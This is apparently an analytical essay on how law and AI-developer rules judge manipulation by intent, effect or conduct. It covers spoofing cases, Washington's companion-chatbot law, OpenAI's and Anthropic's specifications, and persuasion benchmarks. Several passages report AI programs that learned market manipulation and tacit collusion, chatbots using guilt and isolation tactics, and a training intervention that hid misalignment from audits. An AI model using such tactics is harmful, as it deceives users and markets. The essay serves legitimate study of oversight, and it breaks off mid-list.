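A bomber destroys his own cargo on a plane to collect the insurance. He knows the passengers will almost certainly die, but would be just as happy if they survived. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent to such a case, and the deaths don't count as intended. Ward and colleagues accept the same result for a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will destroy a neighbour's car.

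English law can treat such a bomber as a murderer because it recognizes oblique intent. Ashton defines a system as obliquely intending a side effect if it intends something else and believes the side effect is almost certain, either given its action alone or given that the action achieves the result it wants. The second condition covers a bomb with only a one in ten chance of exploding, because the deaths are unlikely when the bomber plants it but almost certain if his plan works.

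Suppose a companion chatbot aims to keep a user talking and expects that she will almost certainly lose touch with her friends as a result. If her isolation makes her talk more, it may be a means, and otherwise it is a side effect. An auditor doesn't need to find out which if the standard includes oblique intent, which covers side effects foreseen as almost certain. But more cases of harmless influence then count as intended. For example, a news service that foresees that an accurate report will upset its readers obliquely intends to upset them. Anyone using this standard therefore has to say which side effects are unacceptable.

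### Recklessness

Some harm is neither aimed at nor foreseen as nearly certain. A recommender that keeps showing a teenager material about self-harm because they keep looking at it may have no information about its effect on them. Criminal law has weaker mental standards for such harm, which can be applied to the false seat count as follows.

| Standard | What an auditor would have to show |
|---|---|
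| Direct intention | The assistant gave the count to produce the purchase or the false belief |
| Oblique intention | It was aiming at something else, but expected the false belief almost certainly to follow |
| Recklessness | It was aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk that the count was wrong, and gave it anyway |
| Negligence | It was unaware of the risk, but should have been aware of it |

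The recklessness standard resembles Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator can be reckless about how she influences someone. Under the US Model Penal Code, which Ashton quotes, disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. To prove recklessness, an auditor has to show what the assistant was aware of, but not what it wanted.

The harder task is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ashton notes that a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is different from the same chance of killing someone, so the limit has to depend on the severity of the harm. The number of conversations matters too. If each conversation independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of seriously misleading a customer, the chance of at least one such case in 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

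It is also unclear whether to compare the assistant with a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. Judges and jurors usually know what a person can be expected to notice, but they have little idea what a given program should notice. Recklessness still requires awareness, so if the recommender has no information about the danger of self-harm material, a court could only apply a negligence standard to it or judge the people who built it.

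### The Texas Act

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* makes intention a condition of its rule on manipulation. The rule, codified in the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime.

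The prohibition applies to "a person" who develops or deploys the system, so it most naturally concerns the intention of that person or company, not of the software. Elsewhere the Act forbids deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The false claim about seats falls outside the rule on manipulation even if the airline planned it, because buying a ticket is not a listed harm.

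The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. In its analysis of the Texas bill, the Texas Legislature cited testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" invade privacy, perpetuate bias or make bad decisions. A rule that requires intention is poorly suited to inadvertent harm. For example, a companion chatbot could learn to encourage self-harm because despairing users talked for longer. If nobody at the company intended this, the company would probably not have broken the rule, even if tests showed that the chatbot was aiming to do so.

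Such tests could still matter as evidence about the company. Ashton argues that a working definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for an owner to claim not to know what its system was trying to do, and that courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the rule. After a complaint, the office can demand descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring, and other relevant documents. These records could show what the company wanted or knew.

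A company then has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. The Act also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, which gives companies less reason to avoid testing. On its face, that defence doesn't require the company to have fixed what it found.

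## Intent in market manipulation law and trading algorithms

To enforce its AI rule, Texas will have to infer a company's intent from the company's records. Prosecutors already make that kind of inference in US futures market cases, even when a computer program placed every order. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. An exchange's order book lists the offers that no one has accepted yet.

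### How spoofing works

Suppose a trader wants to buy five contracts at $10.01 and bids that price, but sellers are asking $10.02. She then offers to sell 250 contracts she does not want to sell, 150 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.03.

| Price | Order book before | Order book after |
|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | 20 for sale | 120 for sale |
| $10.02 | 10 for sale | 160 for sale |
| $10.01 | none | 5 wanted |
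| $10.00 | 15 wanted | 15 wanted |
| $9.99 | 20 wanted | 20 wanted |

The book now shows offers to sell 280 contracts and bids for only 40. Other traders, many of them programs, treat this as a sign that the price will fall, and one of them sells her five contracts at $10.01. Half a second later she cancels her offers to sell 250. They were unlikely to trade in that time, because her offers at $10.02 were queued behind ten earlier ones. She can then run the scheme in reverse to sell her five contracts for more than she paid.

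This is spoofing. The trader made no false statement, and anyone could have accepted her large offers while they were open.

An honest trader can leave the same record. A market maker, who earns a living by offering both to buy and to sell, might bid for five contracts and offer 250 that he wants to sell. If the price then rises on another exchange, his offers are now too cheap and he withdraws them. Anyone who sold to him at $10.01 in the meantime has lost as much as the spoofer's victim.

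A limit on cancellations would not separate manipulators from legitimate traders, since high-frequency traders cancel about 98 per cent of their orders, according to a defendant's lawyers in the case described below. A ban on large orders that move the price would punish anyone who wants to buy or sell a lot. The remaining difference is whether the trader wanted the large orders to trade when she placed them, so US law uses that as the test.

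### What US and EU law ask

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, can use three main rules against manipulation. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, takes a different approach.

| Rule | What the trading must have done | What the trader must have had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Placed a bid or offer | An intent, at that moment, to cancel it before it traded |
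| US ban on price manipulation | Caused an artificial price | An intent to cause it |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Used a manipulative or deceptive scheme | Intent or recklessness |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Given, or been likely to give, false or misleading signals, or secured an artificial price | Nothing, but the trader can plead legitimate reasons |

Congress banned spoofing in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In the leading appeal, *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) explains that prosecutors need not show that the market moved, so the ban also covers attempts that fail. It does not cover a trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order, which the exchange cancels unless it can execute the whole order immediately, because that trader wants to trade.

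Recklessness under Rule 180.1 means a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is hard to believe the trader was unaware of the danger. It could apply to a firm that watched its program spoof for a month and left it running, but probably not to one that did not suspect the spoofing.

A European regulator can fine a trader for market manipulation without proving intent, although the companion directive on criminal penalties does require it. A trader can defend himself by proving that he had legitimate reasons, but he must also show that his conduct fits a market practice that the national regulator has formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few. An honest market maker would therefore do better to argue that his offers gave no false signal, because he was willing to trade at those prices. That argument depends on his intentions, even though the test was supposed to work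 without them.

### United States v. Coscia

In 2011 Michael Coscia commissioned two trading programs from a developer, Jeremiah Park, and used them for about ten weeks. In one round of copper trading, Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price, and then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The apparent demand attracted a buyer. He next bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed offers to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765, which made supply look plentiful and attracted a seller. He then cancelled the large orders.

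The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned Coscia one small price step on five contracts. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. A witness from the trading firm Citadel said the firm had lost $480 to him in 400 milliseconds.

Coscia argued that his orders were real, since other traders could accept them and sometimes did. The jury therefore had to decide whether he already meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Prosecutors offered three kinds of evidence that he did.

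The first was Coscia's request for the program. Park testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market.

The program's design was also evidence of Coscia's intent. It cancelled large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once the small order had filled, or as soon as a large order began to fill. A trader who wants to sell 184 contracts does not usually cancel the order because it has begun to fill. Coscia told regulators "That's just how it was programmed" when they asked why only the large orders had this protection.

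The trading record was consistent with the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while other traders' ratios ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

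The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeal court upheld the conviction in August 2017. Ripple wrote that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but that a jury could easily infer intent from all of it together. Law360 (2017) reported that Ripple had called Park's testimony critical at the hearing.

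Formal definitions of intention depend on what an agent would have done if things had gone differently. Here a person had specified that in the code by programming the algorithm to withdraw the large order if it started to trade.

In August 2025 the same appeal court built on this reasoning when it ruled against three former JPMorgan traders, who had argued that spoofing was not fraud because their orders did not misrepresent an essential element of the bargain. The law firm Quinn Emanuel summarizes the decision as holding that spoofing is fraud. Prosecutors may therefore charge it as fraud, but they still have to show that somebody intended to cancel the orders.

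### A strategy nobody asked for

A program that learns by itself may have no Park to testify about it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether such a program could discover manipulation. He used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, in a simulated stock market with 900 ordinary traders:

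1. The algorithm created 10,000 random schedules, each a list of 800 moves. A move was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.
2. The simulation ran the market with each schedule in turn and recorded its profit.
3. The 400 most profitable schedules survived unchanged. Many of the others became mixtures of two survivors, and all of the others received random changes.
4. The algorithm repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million runs of the market.

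The winning schedule bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. The simulated traders partly followed trends, so they predicted further rises and drove the price higher after the program had slowed its own buying. The program then sold to them. Mizuta, who had not programmed any trading strategy, calls this "nothing but market manipulation".

He also ran the search on a fixed price record, as firms do when they test a strategy on historical data (backtesting). The program's trades could not move the price, so the best schedule bought while the stock was cheap. In an incentive diagram, backtesting removes the path from the program's trades through the price to its reward. The drawback is that the program learns nothing about how its trades affect prices, and a firm placing large orders needs to account for that effect.

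Mizuta's result shows only that such learning is possible. He ran the full search once, and every schedule faced the same sequence of random events. The market was also easy to manipulate, because traders could give past price trends a weight of up to 100 but the stock's underlying value a weight of at most 1.

The ban on spoofing would not cover the winning schedule, since the program never cancelled an order. A prosecutor would have to allege price manipulation instead and find somebody who intended to create an artificial price. The builder did not intend to create one, and the schedule is a list of 800 moves, with no beliefs or plans for an auditor to examine.

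### Programs that learn to collude

Two programs can also learn to hold back from competing with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where two programs know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. If both trade heavily on that knowledge, the price moves close to that value and leaves them little profit. If both trade cautiously, they earn more, but each could do better for one period by trading heavily while the other holds back.

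The programs can't communicate. Each sees the last price, the asset's last value and its new value, and keeps a table of how good every trade size has proved in every situation. After each trade it revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on the future, set at 0.95. The programs usually choose the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes try one at random, which they do less often over time.

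The researchers placed the resulting profit π on a scale from competition to a perfect cartel:

Δ = (π − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In a market with little random trading, the programs captured an average of about three-quarters of the extra profit that a cartel could have made (Δ ≈ 0.75 over 1,000 runs).

The two trading programs' behavior resembled an enforced agreement to hold back. When there is little random trading, the price shows whether the other program held back. Both programs traded cautiously after a moderate price movement, but after a strong one they traded heavily, which reduced their profits much as a punishment would.

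When random trading was heavy, the price no longer revealed what the other program had done, yet the programs still held back. If bad luck turned a large trade into a large loss, the program's estimate of that trade's value fell too low. The program then avoided the trade, so the estimate stayed too low. If good luck pushed the estimate too high, the program kept repeating the trade and the estimate came down. As a result, the programs undervalued large trades. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

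An auditor looking for intentions inside the programs might find something like a plan in the first market, where each program's restraint depends on how the price has responded, but only a shared mistake in the second. Both behaviors make prices less informative and trading harder for everyone else. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that when random trading is light, the programs' profits come mainly from investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and when it is heavy, mainly from the random traders.

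Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This is a fair point about current law, since US antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the second mechanism would not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research. The other investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called, but Brown's objection exposes a problem for a test of effects. Traders with private information have always traded cautiously to avoid revealing it, and outside a simulation nobody can calculate the competitive profit needed to judge when they are too cautious.

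It is also uncertain how much of this would happen in a real market. The programs learned side by side for 20 million to 50 billion periods, and real markets may change long before so many periods have passed. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets too. That makes the long training more realistic, but rival firms would presumably train their programs separately.

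### Who should answer for a learned strategy

Gregory Scopino, a legal scholar whose work Mizuta cites, argued that under US rules the builder of a trading program may escape responsibility if the program manipulates a market and the builder did not intend it to. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of a paper they wrote with Wolf-Georg Ringe, Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) extend this concern to causation. If nobody can explain why an opaque program traded as it did, it is hard to trace an artificial price to anyone's decision.

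Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law is better equipped than this suggests. They would have courts attribute an AI system's actions to the people and companies responsible for it, as the law on agents and corporations already allows. This helps identify a defendant, but a court would still need a basis for inferring an intent to cancel orders. In Coscia's case, much of that basis came from a programmer and the instructions he was given.

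One alternative is to punish negligent supervision. The CFTC already requires registered firms to supervise their trading diligently, and it need not prove that a firm that failed to do so intended to manipulate the market. It is hard to decide what a diligent firm would have noticed, since even the developers of a learning program may be unable to predict its behaviour. But given the published experiments, a firm that rewards a program for profits in a market its own trades can move has less excuse for failing to foresee manipulation.

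Strict liability would make the firm pay even if it had taken every precaution. This would give firms a strong reason to find out what their programs do, but courts would still have to decide which trades are manipulative. If a program placed 250 offers and withdrew them, a court would have to decide whether it behaved like the spoofer or the market maker. Firms might also abandon useful trading that they could not prove innocent.

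In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Yavar Bathaee criticizes strict liability and prefers a sliding scale. Courts would keep the ordinary requirements of intent and causation when people supervise a program or can understand it, and relax them when a firm lets an opaque program run by itself. A firm could exploit this by appointing a nominal supervisor who approves whatever the program does, so courts would have to check how much the supervisor really controlled.

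Changing the definition of manipulation is a more direct solution. In his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) calls for a "harm-centric" definition and several layers of liability. A regulator could then act against Mizuta's program without finding anyone who had wanted the price to rise. But a pension fund that buys a million shares also raises the price, and trend-followers who buy in response may lose money. A definition based on harm would have to exempt the fund somehow.

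Regulators could also act before a program starts trading. Mizuta suggests obliging builders to prevent manipulation, and in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl favour regulation that follows a system from development into use. EU rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms, but not every kind of test would catch manipulation. Backtesting would have missed Mizuta's strategy, because the program's trades could not change the past prices it was tested on. Collusion is even harder to catch in advance, because it depends on how a rival's program reacts, and the testing firm has no access to that program.

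Goldstein proposes addressing the conditions that make collusion easier, such as a few firms controlling the technology and data, or the use of similar algorithms. No one would then need to prove intent or measure harm in a particular trade. But this approach would do nothing about a program that manipulates a market by itself, as Mizuta's did.

### Legitimate reasons

Effect tests therefore depend heavily on which reasons for trading count as legitimate. The pension fund has a legitimate reason because it wants to own the shares. So does a trader who withdraws an offer because the price has changed on another exchange, and a regulator can check that reason against the other exchange's records.

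With a learning program, the regulator could go further and replay the half-second in a simulated market. If the program keeps its 250 offers open when the other exchange's price stays still, the price change probably explains the original withdrawal. If it withdraws them anyway as soon as it has its five contracts, the price was not the reason. Like Coscia's cancellation rules, the replay can show why the program cancels, and nobody has to testify about what the program was for. But the regulator has to decide beforehand which reasons to accept, and an honest trader whose reason isn't on the list could fail the test.

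## The case for rules on conduct

A spoofer and an honest market maker can place identical orders, so a regulator has to ask why each of them did it. Someone reviewing a conversation has more evidence. She can check the shop assistant's claim about the boots against the stock records and read the rest of the conversation for threats or guilt trips. A conduct rule restricts false claims, threats and guilt trips, whatever the assistant intended and whatever the customer bought.

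Conduct rules are attractive mainly because an assistant can follow them while it is writing. An assistant selling boots can compare its draft message with the stock figure, which is usually enough to avoid a false claim. A reviewer can later make the same comparison for a single conversation. When the assistant is writing, nobody knows whether the customer will buy the boots or what she would have done otherwise, and the assistant has no record of what its training rewarded.

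A conduct rule also applies regardless of how the assistant learned the behavior. An assistant that uses false urgency it learned from old sales copy breaks the rule, even if nobody rewarded the behavior and the assistant had no aim in using it. The rule can also give an overseer who approves each message, as in MONA, the standard she needs to judge it.

The rule holds even when the manipulation would do some good. The invented statistic that got Tomasz to quit smoking breaks any rule against false statements. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar case from OpenAI's guidance. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, and the airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, even though the lie would save the user money and cost the airline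 very little. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

### Two ways to write the rule

Rules on conduct can ban specific tactics, such as claiming false urgency or making people feel guilty. They can also set a general standard for the means an assistant may use, such as evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Under a general standard, the assistant has to judge whether a message fits. Traffic law uses both approaches. A speed limit bans something specific, while a duty to drive carefully leaves the driver, and later perhaps a court, to decide what care required.

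### Washington's list

Washington State chose a list for companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Governor Bob Ferguson signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). An operator that knows a user is a minor, or that directs its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". The House's text of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), gives eight examples:

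- prompting the user to come back for companionship or emotional support
- excessive praise "designed to" create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- output "designed to" isolate the user from family and friends, or to make the chatbot the only source of emotional support
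- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults
- statements "designed to" discourage breaks, or suggestions that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them

The item on feigned distress shows how well a list can work. A teenager writes that she has to go to bed, and the chatbot answers that it will be so lonely without her. A reviewer can see both messages in the transcript and doesn't need to find out whether she stayed.

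Other parts of the list are harder to check. "Designed to" appears in three of the eight examples, so a reviewer has to determine somebody's purpose, presumably the operator's. The general clause, also quoted in a review of the signed bill by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), refers to techniques that "cause" the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship, which is an effect. Effects also matter in court, because the people who can sue are those who were injured. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, they can claim their actual damages, which a judge may up to triple, subject to a cap of $25,000.

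### Lists for testing models

Researchers also use lists to find manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion, such as a bad purchase, and harm in the process, and they focus on the process. Their taxonomy links mechanisms of persuasion, such as building rapport, seeming human, personalization and deception, to the model features that contribute to them. A developer can look for these features in a model's output before anyone is harmed, for example by prompting a second language model to classify text as manipulative or by training a classifier to do so.

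Most of these mechanisms would be poor targets for a ban because they also have harmless uses. A tutor that adapts its explanations to a student is personalizing them, and a friendly tone builds rapport. El-Sayed and colleagues also map the conditions in which persuasion takes place, since the same feature can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, tests language models for a list of behaviours. Its 660 prompts cover six categories: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphism, harmful generation and "sneaking", which means altering the meaning of a text that the user only wanted rephrased. Other language models grade the replies. Sneaking is a good item for a list because a grader can compare the two texts. Harmful generation hardly belongs under manipulation, since a model that gives dangerous instructions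 to someone who asked for them hasn't manipulated that person. A developer should therefore look at each category's score separately.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the current version of OpenAI's model specification, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026 and replaced one from 18 August. OpenAI has organized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care.

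In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares a new version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* with the old one. He describes its contents as "deontological principles and rules of action", meaning duties that don't depend on results, and finds its "red line" principles unchanged. The October 2025 version states one of these principles as a promise not to let anyone use OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "undermining human autonomy". The promise covers a whole category of influence without naming any tactic.

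More specific rules and worked examples supply much of the remaining guidance. ChatGPT should not use what it has learned about a user to steer its answers without her knowledge. According to Clubic, someone who has described herself as a committed Democrat should get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling unless she asks for a partisan view. A reviewer can check this by asking the same question with and without her history. When ChatGPT compares job offers, it may apply priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must show those assumptions and let her correct them.

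Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its current approach on 22 January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* sets a general standard for influence. Claude should rely only on "legitimate epistemic actions" such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant", but it may not bribe someone to believe a claim or use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also asks Claude not to create false impressions by lying, framing or "selective emphasis", and forbids even white lies about a disappointing gift.

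Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules, partly because rules fail in situations that their writers didn't foresee. But it grants that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Its constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions doesn't include manipulation, although Anthropic wants honesty in general to work almost like an absolute rule.

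Neither company's wording is entirely about means, and neither is Washington's:

| Text | Design | Wording about aims | Wording about effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's HB 2225 | List of techniques under a general clause | "designed to" | "cause" the chatbot to prolong an emotional relationship |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Broad prohibition, specific rules and worked examples | "with an agenda" | "undermining human autonomy" |
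| Claude's constitution | Permitted means | "attempting to influence" | "bypass their rational agency" |

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI wrote of not steering users "with an agenda". Read strictly, these words would bring back the problems that conduct rules were supposed to avoid, because a reviewer would need to know what went on in someone's mind to show that a message bypassed her rational agency. In practice, a reviewer will probably look at the kind of message instead, and treat a false deadline as illegitimate whether or not the customer stopped thinking.

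The two companies' rules also differ in scope. Anthropic's honesty standard covers only Claude's own sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay for a user without breaking it. A request for help manipulating a sister falls under Anthropic's guidance on avoiding harm instead. OpenAI's red line applies to what people use its models for, so it also covers a campaign that has ChatGPT write manipulative messages to voters.

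### The disclosure test

Anthropic gives Claude a further test for cases the standard leaves unclear. Anthropic considers it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or in a way it expects would upset them if they found out.

The test handles many cases well. No shop would want its assistant to add, "I said there were only two pairs left so that you would hurry." But a smoker who wants to quit could hear "I'm showing you this picture because I hope it will frighten you into quitting" without minding, and still find the picture useful.

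Disclosure works best against covert influence. It is much less useful against pressure, because a nagging teenager or a husband who threatens to hurt himself has already disclosed everything.

A bigger weakness is that the influencer applies the test to itself. A model trained on users' approval may predict, correctly, that most people enjoy flattery and wouldn't mind being told about it. A model with bad judgement may fail to identify what it would need to hide. It is also unclear what it means for a language model to be comfortable. A developer could avoid these problems by having the assistant state its reason in the message and asking test users whether they object, but the test would then measure people's reactions and would no longer have the advantage of checking conduct alone.

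The test can raise false alarms too. Someone driving a friend to her own surprise party wouldn't be comfortable explaining the detour. A shop may also have ordinary business reasons for keeping its instructions to the assistant confidential. Anthropic permits this as long as Claude doesn't deny that the instructions exist. Because Anthropic presents the test as a heuristic, a false alarm should lead only to a second look.

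### A warning, a list of crashes and a compliment

Suppose a developer bans false statements, appeals to fear, and flattery. Three messages show how these rules and a standard like Anthropic's lead to different judgments.

Tomasz asks an assistant why he should stop smoking, and it shows him a photograph of a diseased lung. The list forbids the photograph because it appeals to fear. The general standard allows it if smoking commonly causes the disease shown, because the fear is then accurate and directly relevant to his decision. If the photograph shows a rare condition and the caption implies that most smokers get it, the general standard forbids it too.

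The nervous traveller asks how dangerous flying is, and the assistant only describes six real crashes. Every statement is true, so the developer's list might not prohibit the answer if its tone is neutral. The developer could add "leaving out relevant facts" to the list, but every answer leaves something out. The general standard's rule on selective emphasis covers this case, because describing six crashes without saying how many flights land safely gives a false impression of the risk. The same six crashes would be a fine answer for a student who wanted examples of accidents caused by ice.

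Even Anthropic's standard allows some selective emphasis. In one of its examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether he could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily tell him that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight brings a clarity he didn't have at the time, and that his grief reflects how much he cared. This answer is also selective, but it should not leave him believing anything false, unlike the traveller, who comes away with a wrong idea of the danger.

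Finally, suppose an assistant writes, "You ask better questions than almost anyone. Would you like to upgrade to the premium plan?" The list covers this flattery, but it might also cover a mathematics tutor who tells a student her proof was neat and asks her to try a harder one. The general standard separates the two cases because the quality of the student's proof is relevant to whether she is ready for a harder one, whereas the quality of a customer's questions is irrelevant to whether the premium plan is worth the money. The assistant also probably has no basis for comparing the customer with other people.

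Washington's list would probably not cover the upgrade message even if the customer were 15 and the assistant were a companion chatbot. The example about praise covers only praise designed to create attachment or prolong use, and the example about purchases applies only if the chatbot presents the payment as necessary for the relationship.

A compliment that is true but irrelevant to the request is harder to judge. If a customer asks a good question and the assistant says so just before it mentions the premium plan, two careful graders could disagree about that message. They could learn more by checking across a thousand conversations whether the assistant praises people more often when it is about to ask for something. But they would then be judging a pattern of behaviour, and could no longer decide the case from one transcript.

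### New tactics and innocent uses

A list covers only the tactics its drafters thought of. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, told a Washington House committee in January 2026 that referring to themselves in the first person is companion chatbots' most powerful manipulative technique, and that HB 2225 didn't mention it. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus doubted that a notice every three hours could counter it. The House text still doesn't list it. Adding it would change how nearly every chatbot talks, since even "I don't know" uses the first person.

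Lists also cover conduct that nobody meant to ban. A girl with a violent father might ask a companion chatbot whether she should tell him that she has called a helpline. Good advice would be to keep it from him for now, but that is encouraging a minor to withhold information from a parent. A court could avoid this absurd result by holding either that the father is not a trusted adult, or that the advice did nothing to prolong an emotional relationship and so was not a manipulative engagement technique. The second holding would rely on the clause about effects, which makes the law harder to apply in other cases but would protect a useful answer here.

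Legislators can answer the complaint about missing tactics by leaving the list open. Washington's eight techniques follow the word "including", so an unlisted technique could still fall under the general clause. Mondaq advises operators that behaviour becomes riskier the closer it comes to the listed categories, particularly when a chatbot repeats borderline techniques over a long relationship. Operators therefore have a reason to review the months of minor remarks that worried Krook.

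An open list makes it less certain what the law covers. Reason Foundation's public comment, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), objected to the bill's vague definitions and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. That request conflicts with the change Pincus wants, because wording broad enough to cover techniques nobody has thought of will be hard to test. For a law that lets people sue, the foundation has the better argument. A company should be able to tell in advance what will make it liable, and a legislature can amend a list when a new tactic appears. The delay in amending it matters more when AI systems find new tactics themselves than when only users invent them.

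### Relying on the model's judgement

General standards have a different weakness because they depend on the judgment of whoever applies them. A model that can't tell a relevant appeal to fear from an irrelevant one will break the standard without recognizing the violation. Worse, training that taught a model to manipulate may also have taught it to classify its own tactics as legitimate.

Using a grader to decide doesn't remove the problem. *SpecEval* (2025) used judge models to check whether 16 models' answers followed their providers' published rules. The judges mainly came from the same provider as the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier Claude constitution in 84 per cent of cases on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules in 79 per cent, with lower scores on some important ones, including the rule on avoiding political manipulation. These figures measure how consistent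 a company's rules, model and judge are with one another. If the model and the judge both fail to recognise some flattery, the score will still be high. Using human judges and models from other companies would make the check more independent.

Anthropic replies that even strict rules still rely on a model's judgement, because the model generalizes from whatever it learns. If a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, the model might learn more broadly to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. A ban on guilt trips could go wrong in the same way if a model learned to avoid specific phrases but applied the same pressure in other ways.

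There is some evidence for this view. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports that one training intervention reduced the measured bad behaviour but not misalignment on other automated audits, which made the remaining problems harder to detect. Training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often insufficient. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, as did training on richer descriptions of its character. These are a company's findings about its own models, and they mostly concern models acting as agents. They would need to be tested on flattery and selective emphasis before being applied there.

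Published examples can also leave graders less room for judgement. If two graders disagree about true but irrelevant praise, the developer can decide the case and add it to the specification, much as courts build up precedents. This works only if the examples are difficult, like the compliment before the premium plan, rather than obvious lies. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have answers that several principles already determine, so neither a reader nor a model learns from them what to do when the principles conflict.

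## Can effects on people be measured?

A rule against guilt trips and false urgency rests partly on the belief that these tactics work. A grader can find the tactics in a transcript but can't tell from it whether they changed anyone's mind. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to conversations with or without them and comparing what people believe and do afterwards.

Google DeepMind published a large set of such experiments in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

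### How the DeepMind experiments worked

Each participant went through four steps:

1. She gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. She might rate a plan for high-speed rail, divide an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or say which of two food supplements she preferred.
2. She learned more about the subject. About a third of participants turned over information cards, and the others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini. Both the cards and the model favoured one side.
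3. She gave her opinion again.
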